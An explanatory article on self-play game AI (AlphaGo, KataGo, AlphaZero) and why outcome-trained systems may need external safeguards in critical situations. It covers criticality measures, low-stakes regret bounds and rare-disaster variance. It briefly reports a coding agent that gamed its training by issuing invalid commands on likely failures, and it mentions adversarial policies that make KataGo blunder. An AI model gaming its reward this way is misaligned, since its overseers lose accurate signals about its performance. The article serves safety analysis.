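# Why a game-playing AI may need extra safeguards in critical situations, and how they compare with human checks

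## How a game-playing AI learns from wins and losses

A game-playing AI is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as Go, chess or a video game. Programmers once wrote most of the strategy by hand, but the strongest Go programs now learn it by playing millions of games against copies of themselves and adjusting to the results. The approach became famous in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one.

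This kind of training rewards winning, so it produces systems that do well on average. That is fine in a board game, but it may not be if a similar system flies an aircraft or runs a machine, where one bad action could do harm that no later success makes up for. Engineers can add a separate check that blocks or replaces such an action, much as hospitals and airlines have a second person confirm certain steps an expert takes. Whether a learned system needs such a check depends a good deal on what its training rewarded.

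Go is a clear example of the method because its rules involve no chance and the only reward is the final win or loss. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the difficulty is purely one of scale. A game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, giving roughly $10^{360}$ possibilities.

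KataGo, the strongest open Go program, learns by the same basic method as DeepMind's programs. David Wu created it and described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Volunteers have helped train it on their computers since November 2020, and the KataGo training site now lists more than 106 million training games.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) called it the first official series win by a human on those terms; some analysts had thought a top player might need six stones. Before the match, Shin described beating an AI in an even game as currently impossible, according to the International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

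### The training loop

The original AlphaGo started by imitating about 30 million human moves. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned from the rules alone.

The AI is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. For any board position $s$, the network returns a list of probabilities $p$, one for each possible move, which suggest what to play. It also returns a number $v$ that forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

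Before each move the program looks ahead, which is what "search" means here. It runs 1,600 simulations, taking about 0.4 seconds in all. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play, always taking the move with the highest $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average forecast over the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. $U$ is a bonus for moves that the network likes and that the search has so far neglected:

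$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$ in position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to that move. The sum is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the result to update the averages for every move that led there. Good moves get more visits, and at the end the program turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, $\pi$.

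Moves chosen with search are usually much better than the network's first suggestions. In DeepMind's tests of its longest-trained version, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. (A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.) KataGo considers about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

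The program then plays whole games against itself, using $\pi$ to pick the moves for both sides. It mixes random noise into the network's suggestions so that it also tries moves it would otherwise ignore. When a game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program then labels every position in that game with a result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

Every position now comes with two targets, $\pi$ and $z$, and training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between them and the network's own outputs. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is

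$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the network gave $v = 0.8$ and the player lost, the error is $(-1 - 0.8)^2 = 3.24$. The second term compares the network's suggestions with those of the search. If the search gave 1,200 visits to one move and 400 to another, $\pi$ is 0.75 and 0.25. If the network gave the same moves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the term is about 0.81. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network matched the search. In the last term, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $c$ is a small constant (0.0001 for AlphaGo Zero). This term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its training games.

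A better network improves the search, and the improved search produces better games for training the next network. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version began producing the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best version. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

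AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set the game outcome $z$ to 0 for a draw and cut the search to 800 simulations per move during training. They also updated a single network continually instead of requiring each new network to beat the previous best. Training took 44 million games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go.

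### What one result can teach

Go is too big to check by hand, but Chomp is small enough to solve. Players take turns picking a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. On a grid two squares high and three wide, the first player can always win by starting with the bottom-right corner.

Suppose a half-trained program plays both sides as follows:

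1. First takes the top-right square, and the one beneath it goes too. This is a mistake. It leaves a two-by-two block, from which Second can force a win by taking the bottom-right corner.
2. Second misses that and takes the bottom-left square, which removes the whole bottom row.
3. First takes the right-hand one of the two squares that remain.
4. Second has only the poisoned square left, and loses.

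First won, so $z$ is +1 for the two positions where First was to move and −1 for the two where Second was. Three of those four labels agree with perfect play. The wrong one is for the two-by-two block, where Second had a forced win but the label is −1, a loss. If the network had correctly favoured Second there, with $v = 0.6$, training on this game would wrongly push $v$ towards −1. The result also doesn't show that First's opening move was a mistake, because First won.

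Training on more games improves the forecast only up to a point, because the forecast with the smallest squared error over many games is the average of $z$. If Second finds the winning corner in a fraction $q$ of the games that reach this block, and loses the rest, $v$ settles at $2q - 1$. That is 0 when $q = 0.5$, but −0.98 when $q = 0.01$, which makes First's blunder look like a nearly certain win. The forecast accurately predicts how players like these tend to do, but it is badly wrong for a good opponent, who would find the winning corner.

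Search would fix this case. The whole game has only 58 possible lines of play, so 1,600 simulations would soon find the corner. In Go, 1,600 simulations cover an extremely small part of the game tree, and most of them stop at a position where the program can rely only on the network's forecast.

Wu ran into the same shortage of information when building KataGo. Wu wrote that an AlphaZero-style program gets "one noisy binary result per entire game". If the network loses because it misjudged one corner of the board, that result does not show that the corner was the cause. Wu therefore had KataGo also predict the final score and who would own each point at the end of the game. An error in one region then produces a correction in that region, and the program learns from fewer games. But final ownership does not identify the move that lost the corner.

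### Rewarding the result or the steps

Outcome training rewards a system for the final result, such as winning, not for how it got there. In the alternative, training on approved steps, a person or a program with access to the right answer judges individual actions, and the system learns from those judgements.

One stage of the original AlphaGo's training used only wins and losses. After learning to imitate human players, it played against earlier versions of itself, and the training made all its moves in a game more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. In the Chomp game above, that rule would reinforce First's opening blunder along with the good move that followed.

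AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are harder to classify, because their search supplies a target for every move. According to the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an interview with the roboticist Eric Jang, the search suggests "a strictly better action every single move", so the program doesn't have to work out which move won the game. "Strictly" is too strong (DeepMind's own claim is "usually"), but the point is fair. However, the search is part of the program and relies on the forecast $v$, which is learned from wins and losses. Apart from the rules of the game, the training uses no outside judgment of the moves. It makes sense to call this outcome training, though it makes much better use of the outcomes than the first AlphaGo did.

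In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested what happens when an outside judge approves a program's moves during training. They used Connect Four and large Chomp boards, where a solver can work out the best moves exactly. They trained one set of programs in the standard AlphaZero way and another with an extra term in the loss that favoured the solver's moves. Then they had each program play 60 games against itself and compared its moves with the solver's.

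| Game | Standard: games without a mistake | Standard: moves matching the solver | With approved moves: games without a mistake | With approved moves: moves matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 0 of 60 | 61% | 34 of 60 | 95% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 0 of 60 | 47% | 60 of 60 | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 79% | 0 of 60 | 85% |

Approved steps helped in every game, greatly in Chomp but only modestly in Connect Four. The Connect Four numbers may slightly overstate the mistakes, because that solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and some moves counted as mistakes could still lead to a slower win. But Kong and colleagues traced a game in which the standard program moved between winning, drawn and lost positions, so slow wins can't explain all the mistakes.

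Teaching a program the right moves requires someone who knows them. No solver exists for the full game of Go, and human experts are a poor substitute at this level. DeepMind trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to copy strong human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Relying on a teacher's approval can limit a program to the teacher's level, which is a large part of why training on wins and losses became the main method in Go.

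### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does over the situations it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how badly it can do in any situation it might meet. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a program that wins 999 games in 1,000 and loses the other has an average result of 0.998 and a worst result of −1. Either figure can change without the other changing.

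Most of the AlphaZero recipe concerns average performance. The forecast $v$ is an average of results, as in the Chomp example, and AlphaGo Zero's gate counted wins over 400 games. A new version that played slightly better in general but very badly in one kind of position would pass the gate if that position rarely came up.

Which situations are rare depends on the opponent, and in self-play the opponent is always the program itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) present this as a strength in *AlphaGo Zero* because human knowledge no longer limits the program, but it also narrows the range of situations the program encounters. Dean explains that the forecast would ideally give the chance of winning against a perfect opponent, but nobody has one to collect games from. The first AlphaGo instead estimated its chance of winning against itself.

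Traditional chess programs use minimax, which assumes the best reply at every turn and judges a move by its worst consequence. AlphaZero's search instead averages the forecasts in each branch. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas minimax passes the biggest error up to the move under consideration. The results support their argument, since AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. But a search that samples will skip some moves. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that an earlier generation of researchers insisted on trying every move because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack.

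The Chomp experiment shows how far apart the two measures can be. On the 10×11 board, the program that had learned from approved moves made no mistakes in 60 full games from the usual start. When Kong and colleagues tested it on positions they had reached by random moves, it chose a best move in only 29 of 35. In Go, Husna and Müller (2024) measure a similar gap in *Analysing KataGo*, using endgame puzzles with exact solutions, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents built to steer KataGo into blunders.

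### What a lost game costs

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in its first three days of training. One side lost each game, but these losses did no harm. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that researchers who own a simulator can generate millions of practice runs at negligible cost, and that their main constraint is computing power.

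DeepMind added random noise to self-play so that the program would try moves that are mostly bad, because a few turn out to be good. The program also resigned games that looked hopeless, to save computing time, and DeepMind accepted that up to 5% of the resigned games might have been winnable. Both choices are sensible when a defeat takes only a fraction of a second of computing and the next game starts from an empty board.

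In some uses outside games, mistakes still usually do little harm. Dean lists several systems descended from AlphaGo that are used for practical problems, including video compression for YouTube, where the gain was about 4%, and the layout of computer chips. A badly compressed video wastes some bandwidth, and engineers can reject a poor chip layout before anyone manufactures it.

A program learning to fly in a simulator can crash as often as it likes, because the simulation can be restarted. In a real aircraft, the same program has one attempt, in conditions that the simulator's designers may not have foreseen. The scale of the reward matters too. AlphaZero's training scores every loss as −1, whether narrow or heavy, so risking a loss in one game in a thousand is worthwhile if it wins a few more of the others. If that one loss were a crash with people on board, −1 would understate the harm,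 but a system trained on that score would still accept the risk.

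## What makes a situation critical

A situation is critical if one or a few actions can cause a loss too large or too permanent to recover from. This depends on how large a loss one action can cause, whether anyone can undo the loss, and whether anyone can correct the system before it makes more similar decisions.

A loss can be permanent without being large. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's AI model Claude to classify 998,481 actions that AI agents took through Anthropic's public interface. About 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which usually does little harm. A large loss may also be reversible, as when a company deletes its customer records but can restore them from a backup.

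A loss can also become unavoidable well before it happens. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car driving fast towards stopped traffic. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision immediately, but it can make one unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs $30^2/(2 \times 6) = 75$ metres to stop. At 100 metres from the traffic, it has less than a second left to start braking. At 70 metres it can no longer stop in time, although the crash is still more than two seconds away. The critical decision comes before the 75-metre point, so a safeguard that acts only when a collision is imminent will act too late.

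### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined the opposite case, "low stakes", as a setting where any small set of decisions matters little and only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. He proposed it as a simpler problem for researchers to solve first, and did not claim that the real world is always like this.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use the same definition to argue that a particular AI system would be safe. It has three quantities:

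- $T$ is the total number of decisions the system makes.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the eventual outcome, assuming that the system decides well from then on.
- $k$ is the latency, the number of decisions before training can take account of a mistake. If $k = 100$, the lesson from one decision can first affect the decision 100 places later.

The aim is to limit the system's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than a system that always acts as its developers intend. If the training objective is perfect and the system keeps learning as it works, its regret should be at most some fixed multiple of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, written $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$.

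The limit on the total loss includes the factor $\rho$ because one mistake can add at most that much to the loss, and $k$ because the system may repeat the mistake until training corrects it. The limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions because mistakes become rarer as the system learns, so four times as many decisions only doubles it.

Suppose a shop uses an AI to choose discounts. A bad choice costs at most \$1, training catches up after 100 decisions, and the AI makes a million decisions. If the fixed multiple is 1, the limit is $1 \times 100 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or \$100,000, which is 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit would be \$1 million, or 1 cent per decision.

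Suppose the shop also lets the AI sign supply contracts, and a bad contract can cost \$100,000. The AI could lose $\rho k$, which is \$10 million, before training first corrects it. The limit on its losses over a million decisions becomes \$10 billion, which is no protection for a shop worth \$5 million. Making more decisions doesn't help, because the shop would be bankrupt before the AI had learned enough to benefit from them.

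The guarantee may also not hold for neural networks. Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for convex problems, in which the training error has no misleading low points where learning can get stuck. Neural networks don't meet that condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly but has no proof.

A perfect training objective is also hard to design. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent that the software company Cursor retrains on its users' responses as often as every five hours. Training originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided any penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. The problem did limited harm because users could see the agent's work and Cursor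 could release a corrected version quickly.

In practice, $k$ depends on a company's traffic as well as how often it retrains. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes another Cursor model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so $k$ is around 25 to 33 million requests. The stakes are still low because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, so $\rho$ is tiny. Most other providers release new models only every few months.

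When stakes are low, meaning no decision can do much harm and training soon corrects mistakes, a developer can rely on good average performance and largely ignore the worst case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails when a few errors can do great harm, because retraining would come too late. The case for an external check starts with such situations.

### Small decisions that add up

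Many low-stakes decisions can add up to a large loss. On 1 August 2012, a faulty order system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The system was processing 212 small customer orders, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The firm lost more than \$460 million, or about \$115 per order.

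This was ordinary software running out-of-date code, with no learning involved, but the harm added up in the same way. The average order did little damage, but millions went out before anyone stopped the system. The US financial regulator, the SEC, found that 97 automated emails had referred to the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and it did not act on them that day.

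Knight's staff could recognise the problem once they looked, but Christiano warned of a worse case in which people couldn't. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. AI could still cause a disaster there if people couldn't understand what the steps were leading to. Each decision would be low-stakes and there would be plenty of time to correct it, but nobody would know that it needed correcting.

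Buhl and colleagues raise the same worry about an AI that does research inside an AI company. They note that checks on its finished papers might miss errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful". Their argument therefore depends on the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, which in a critical situation is one or a few. To keep that number high, they would run the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then reset the datacentre.

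### Difficult, uncertain and unfamiliar situations

A situation can be critical without being difficult, and vice versa. Suppose a Go player is 20 points ahead near the end of a game and must choose between two small moves that differ by one point. Finding the better one may take a lot of calculation, but either move wins.

An easy move can be critical. In Go, a surrounded group of stones survives if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both. Suppose a group of 40 stones encloses only three empty points in a row. Playing the middle one makes two eyes, and any experienced player sees this at once. If the opponent plays there first, the group dies. The player loses over 80 points and can't undo the mistake.

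Unfamiliar positions may be harmless too. If an opponent begins by placing a stone in the extreme corner of the board, a program that learned from games against itself will have seen very few games that start this way. But the stone is almost worthless there, and nearly any sensible reply leaves the program ahead.

Uncertainty is also different from criticality. On an empty board the four corners are equivalent, so a network might give the same move in each corner equal probability. It would be completely uncertain which corner to choose, but the choice makes no difference.

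A safeguard may need to respond to critical, unfamiliar and uncertain situations, each for a different reason. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, lists separate occasions for human attention, including the moment before an irreversible contact (critical), a state outside the policy's training (unfamiliar) and a disagreement between the signals that measure success (uncertain).

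Uncertainty gives some indication of how critical a situation is. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that answer questions by searching the web. They took 294 situations from 70 tasks, had the agent choose its action again in each, and measured how much the final result varied. The choice made almost no difference in more than half of the situations and a large difference in about 10%.

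The agent also tended to be more uncertain in the critical situations. Based on the reported effect size, if we compared one critical and one uncritical situation, the agent would be more uncertain in the critical one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That helps Shen and colleagues decide where to concentrate training, but it would be a weak basis for a safeguard, because an agent that is confidently wrong picks the same bad action every time, so its uncertainty and the variation in its results are both low.

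### Measuring criticality

A measure of criticality has to capture how much a mistake matters in a given situation. In the Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, a wrong movement of the paddle hardly matters when the ball is far away, because there is time to correct it. When the ball is close, the same movement can lose a point. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, add that some mistakes are harmless for a player who keeps the ball centred on the paddle but not for one who hits it with the edge.

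Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a moment as the reward that a program would expect to lose if it acted at random for a while:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

Here $\pi$ is the program's policy. $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy, except that it picks $n$ random actions in a row starting at time $t$. $R_\gamma$ is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. If a program would go on to earn 20 points on average, but only 14 if it first took four random actions, the criticality for $n = 4$ is 6.

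Measuring a moment's true criticality means replaying it many times in a simulator, which is too slow during a real game. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a quick substitute, the gap between the program's ratings of its best and worst actions. A big gap suggests that the choice matters. This substitute is unreliable on its own, so they ran 1,000 games and compared the gap with the true criticality at one moment in each, for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

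This gives a safety margin, the largest number of random actions that a program can take with about 95% confidence that the expected loss will stay within a chosen tolerance, $\zeta$ (zeta). On games set aside for testing, the estimated limits held at least 93% of the time.

They then tested whether the margins shrink before something goes wrong. In the Atari game Beamrider, the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. The table gives the average safety margins, at a tolerance of 1, for two programs, one trained with the A3C method and the other with APE-X.

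| Program | Whole game | 4 steps before the ship's destruction | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |
| APE-X | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Just before the A3C program's ship was destroyed, the substitute measure was among its top 5% of values, where margins are thinnest, in 47% of cases. For the APE-X program, the figure was 22%. If the measure were useless, it would be about 5%.

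Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the A3C program's errors. Their experiment supports only a weaker claim, because nobody intervened in the games. A warning one step before the ship is destroyed may come too late to save it, and a few steps of an Atari game last well under a second. Most warnings would also be false alarms. In a game of 5,000 decisions, the top 5% is 250, and the program loses its ship after very few of them.

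### What the measure misses

Measuring criticality with random actions understates how bad the worst mistake could be. If one of ten available actions loses 100 points and the others lose nothing, a single random action has a criticality of 10, but the worst action loses 100. An opponent who tries to make the program take that action is much more dangerous than chance. Grushin and colleagues considered using the action that the program itself rates worst, but rejected this because the program may be wrong about which actions are bad.

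The definition also works poorly when the program is about to make a mistake. Criticality compares random actions with the program's policy, so if the policy is about to crash the ship, random actions may be no worse, and the measured criticality is low. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the substitute measure often stays high in such cases, so it could still give some warning.

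Comparing with the best possible action would avoid the problem. *Critical-State RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents that use tools, takes a similar approach. One of its conditions for a critical state is that the best action beats the policy's average action by a minimum amount. But this requires a good estimate of how well the best action would do, which may not exist for a hard game.

The calculation gives almost no weight to harm that comes much later. In the Atari experiments, a reward's weight fell by 1% with each step into the future, and the simulations stopped after 459 steps, when a loss would count for only about 1% of its full value. This matters little in a fast game, but it would be a serious flaw in a system whose mistakes take weeks to show.

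The largest gap in the criticality measure is harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose a delivery drone earns a point for each parcel and loses nothing for injuring a bystander. If a few random actions would make it hit someone and then fly on to its next delivery, its measured criticality is close to zero and its safety margin looks large.

Bajcsy and Fisac propose keeping people's basic needs, such as freedom from injury, separate from the reward. The system would always have to meet these needs, even if it could gain more reward by violating them. Engineers could also apply the random-action test to a count of injuries instead of the reward, so that the margin measured how close the drone was to hurting someone. The test would still cover only the harms they had thought to count and could simulate.

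## The argument that outcome training is not enough

The argument that a game-playing AI needs a separate safeguard in critical situations has five steps:

1. Outcome training maximises an average.
2. A rare disaster barely changes that average.
3. A larger penalty for the disaster doesn't fix this.
4. Ordinary testing won't reveal the disasters that remain.
5. So the protection must come from outside the policy.

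The first four steps are mostly right when developers train and test a system on the kinds of situations it usually meets. The fifth is the weakest, because developers can make rare situations common during training. If that works well enough, the policy can learn to protect itself.

### Maximising an average

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, write the goal of this kind of training as

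$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar{s}\sim P_\theta}[R(\bar{s})]$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is an episode, one complete run such as a game or a drive, and $R(\bar{s})$ is its total reward. $P_\theta$ gives the probability of each possible episode when the policy has weights $\theta$. The training algorithm searches for the weights that give the highest average reward. It can't calculate that average exactly, so it runs some episodes and makes the actions in each one more or less likely according to the reward that followed.

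A developer could instead use risk-averse training, for example by maximising the average of the worst 1% of episodes. Suppose an accident loses 100 points and happens once in a million episodes. It lowers the ordinary average by 0.0001 and the average of the worst 1% by 0.01, which is a hundred times as much but still very little.

Another option is to set a limit on harm. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes the usual method. The policy must satisfy $D(\pi) \leq \eta$, where $D(\pi)$ measures how much harm the policy does and $\eta$ is the most harm the developer will accept. Training raises the penalty for harm when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy stays within the limit, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

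But $D$ is usually an average too, and it has to be estimated from the training episodes. If an accident happens once in a million episodes, nearly every batch of training data will contain no accidents, so the measured harm will be zero and the penalty will fall.

Agents can also still have frequent accidents after constrained training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a standard constrained method on Bullet Safety-Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, and found that 13.2% of episodes ended in catastrophe. With added warnings from an AI model that interprets images, the rate was 12.7%, which was no detectable improvement. In a driving simulator, the warnings cut the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points on the hardest setting but raised it by 18.7 points on the easiest, which had only three training runs. Some Atari agents have also kept causing disasters that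 their training penalised.

### How little a rare disaster counts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a car learning to overtake. An ordinary episode earns a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns $-r$. If accidents have probability $p$, they contribute $-pr$ to the average reward.

Suppose a completed overtake scores 1 and staying behind scores 0. A cautious policy completes 90% of its overtakes and never crashes, so it averages 0.900. An aggressive policy completes 91% but crashes once in a million episodes. With a crash penalty of $r = 1{,}000$, crashes lower its average by only 0.001, to about 0.909. Training therefore favors the aggressive policy unless the penalty exceeds 10,000.

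Other manoeuvres might reward recklessness more. Ordinary rewards here can differ by up to 2, so a developer who wants to keep the accident probability below $p$ for every manoeuvre needs a penalty $r$ much larger than $1/p$. To limit accidents to one in a billion episodes, the penalty would have to be many billions.

The example works only if caution means giving something up. If the safest way to drive were also the fastest, a small penalty would be enough, or none at all. In critical situations, caution often does have a downside, such as a slower journey or an abandoned landing.

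### Why a larger penalty is not enough

A penalty of many billions is easy to type into a program, but it makes the average reward very hard to estimate. The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely it scatters, is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - (\mathbb{E}[R])^2$$

Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the first term, and the other episodes can only add to it. The average reward can't be further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$, because ordinary episodes earn at most 1 in either direction. Therefore

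$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \geq pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

The approximation holds when accidents are rare and $r$ is at least $1/p$. For example, if $p = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 10^7$, which is ten times $1/p$, then $pr^2 = 10^{-6} \times 10^{14} = 10^8$, while the term subtracted from it is about 121. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 10,000.

The standard error of an average over $n$ episodes, roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 10,000, reducing the standard error to 1 takes $10{,}000^2 = 10^8$ episodes, about 100 of which will contain an accident. Even an error of 1 is large when ordinary rewards only range from −1 to 1. Detecting the pushy driver's gain of 0.01 requires a standard error of around 0.01, which takes $10^{12}$ episodes.

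Estimates from smaller batches vary widely. Accidents lower the true average by 10, but a batch of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no accident, in which case its average looks fine. Most of the remaining batches contain one accident, which lowers their average by 1,000.

A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, from each result before learning from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem to estimating the baseline, which would be just as hard. Even without any noise, the policy would need a million episodes on average to encounter its first accident. They conclude that safety rules should stay outside the learning process, in a fixed planner that determines how to carry out the goals set by the learned part.

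Under the 2016 paper's result, learning is still possible but takes a very large number of episodes. KataGo trained on 106 million games, or about $10^8$ episodes. In the paper's experiment, where cars merge in busy traffic, an episode lasts about 25 seconds, so $10^8$ of them would take 79 years of continuous driving. A large fleet could do that within months, but the answer would apply only to the current version of the policy, and the fleet would have about 100 real crashes, whereas crashes in a simulator are harmless.

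A developer can also reward the policy for staying out of danger, so that it can learn without crashing. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a driving agent that received a safety signal at every step and learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty set to zero. This is close to training on approved steps, and it also requires a person or another model that can recognize danger before a crash.

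### Practising on rare cases in a simulator

The best evidence against the argument comes from a driving simulator, Gigaflow. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in it on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years. The training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than \$5 per million kilometres. At that speed, simulating 79 years of driving would take about two hours.

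Up to 150 road users share each simulated world, and the same network controls all of them. The simulator gives each one different rewards, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. This matters for the variance problem because reckless road users make dangerous situations common, so $p$ is no longer tiny.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that as the policy improves, most of its experience is routine driving, such as going straight between junctions, which teaches it almost nothing. They therefore discard up to 80% of the data and train on the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

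The finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the human rate at one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and as high as one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

These numbers aren't comparable because the policy achieved its record among copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested it on 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic, in which a simpler program controlled the other cars. It had 187 collisions, and they judged five to be its fault and avoidable. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so that is at least one avoidable collision per 900 kilometres or so. This shows how much a safety record depends on the traffic around the car. It doesn't show that the policy is worse than a human, because the scenes are much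 harder than ordinary driving and the other cars sometimes behaved absurdly.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later tried to follow Gigaflow in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to use them on real roads. These policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on the CARLA driving benchmark, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow's. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice, so scale may explain much of the gap.

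Some of the failures look harder to fix with more practice:

- The simulator penalised cars for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars drove around it in the oncoming lane. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights under what seems to be a similar rule, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.
- In 63 test scenes, two cars would collide unless one gave way. None collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Copies of the same policy can agree on a habit like this, but a human driver may not share it.

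*TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the other traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. This helps a car learn to deal with good drivers, but it doesn't add hazards that the simulator leaves out, such as a child hidden behind a wall. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, for instance, the car detects everything around it perfectly.

### What ordinary testing can show

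If a system fails each test with probability $p$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $n$ tests with no failures, the developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish without a loss, but that record is compatible with losing 3% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the US aviation regulator's target as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this target by flying alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or over 340,000 years.

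The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Counting clean games would not have revealed the mistakes that the best Chomp program made in randomly reached positions.

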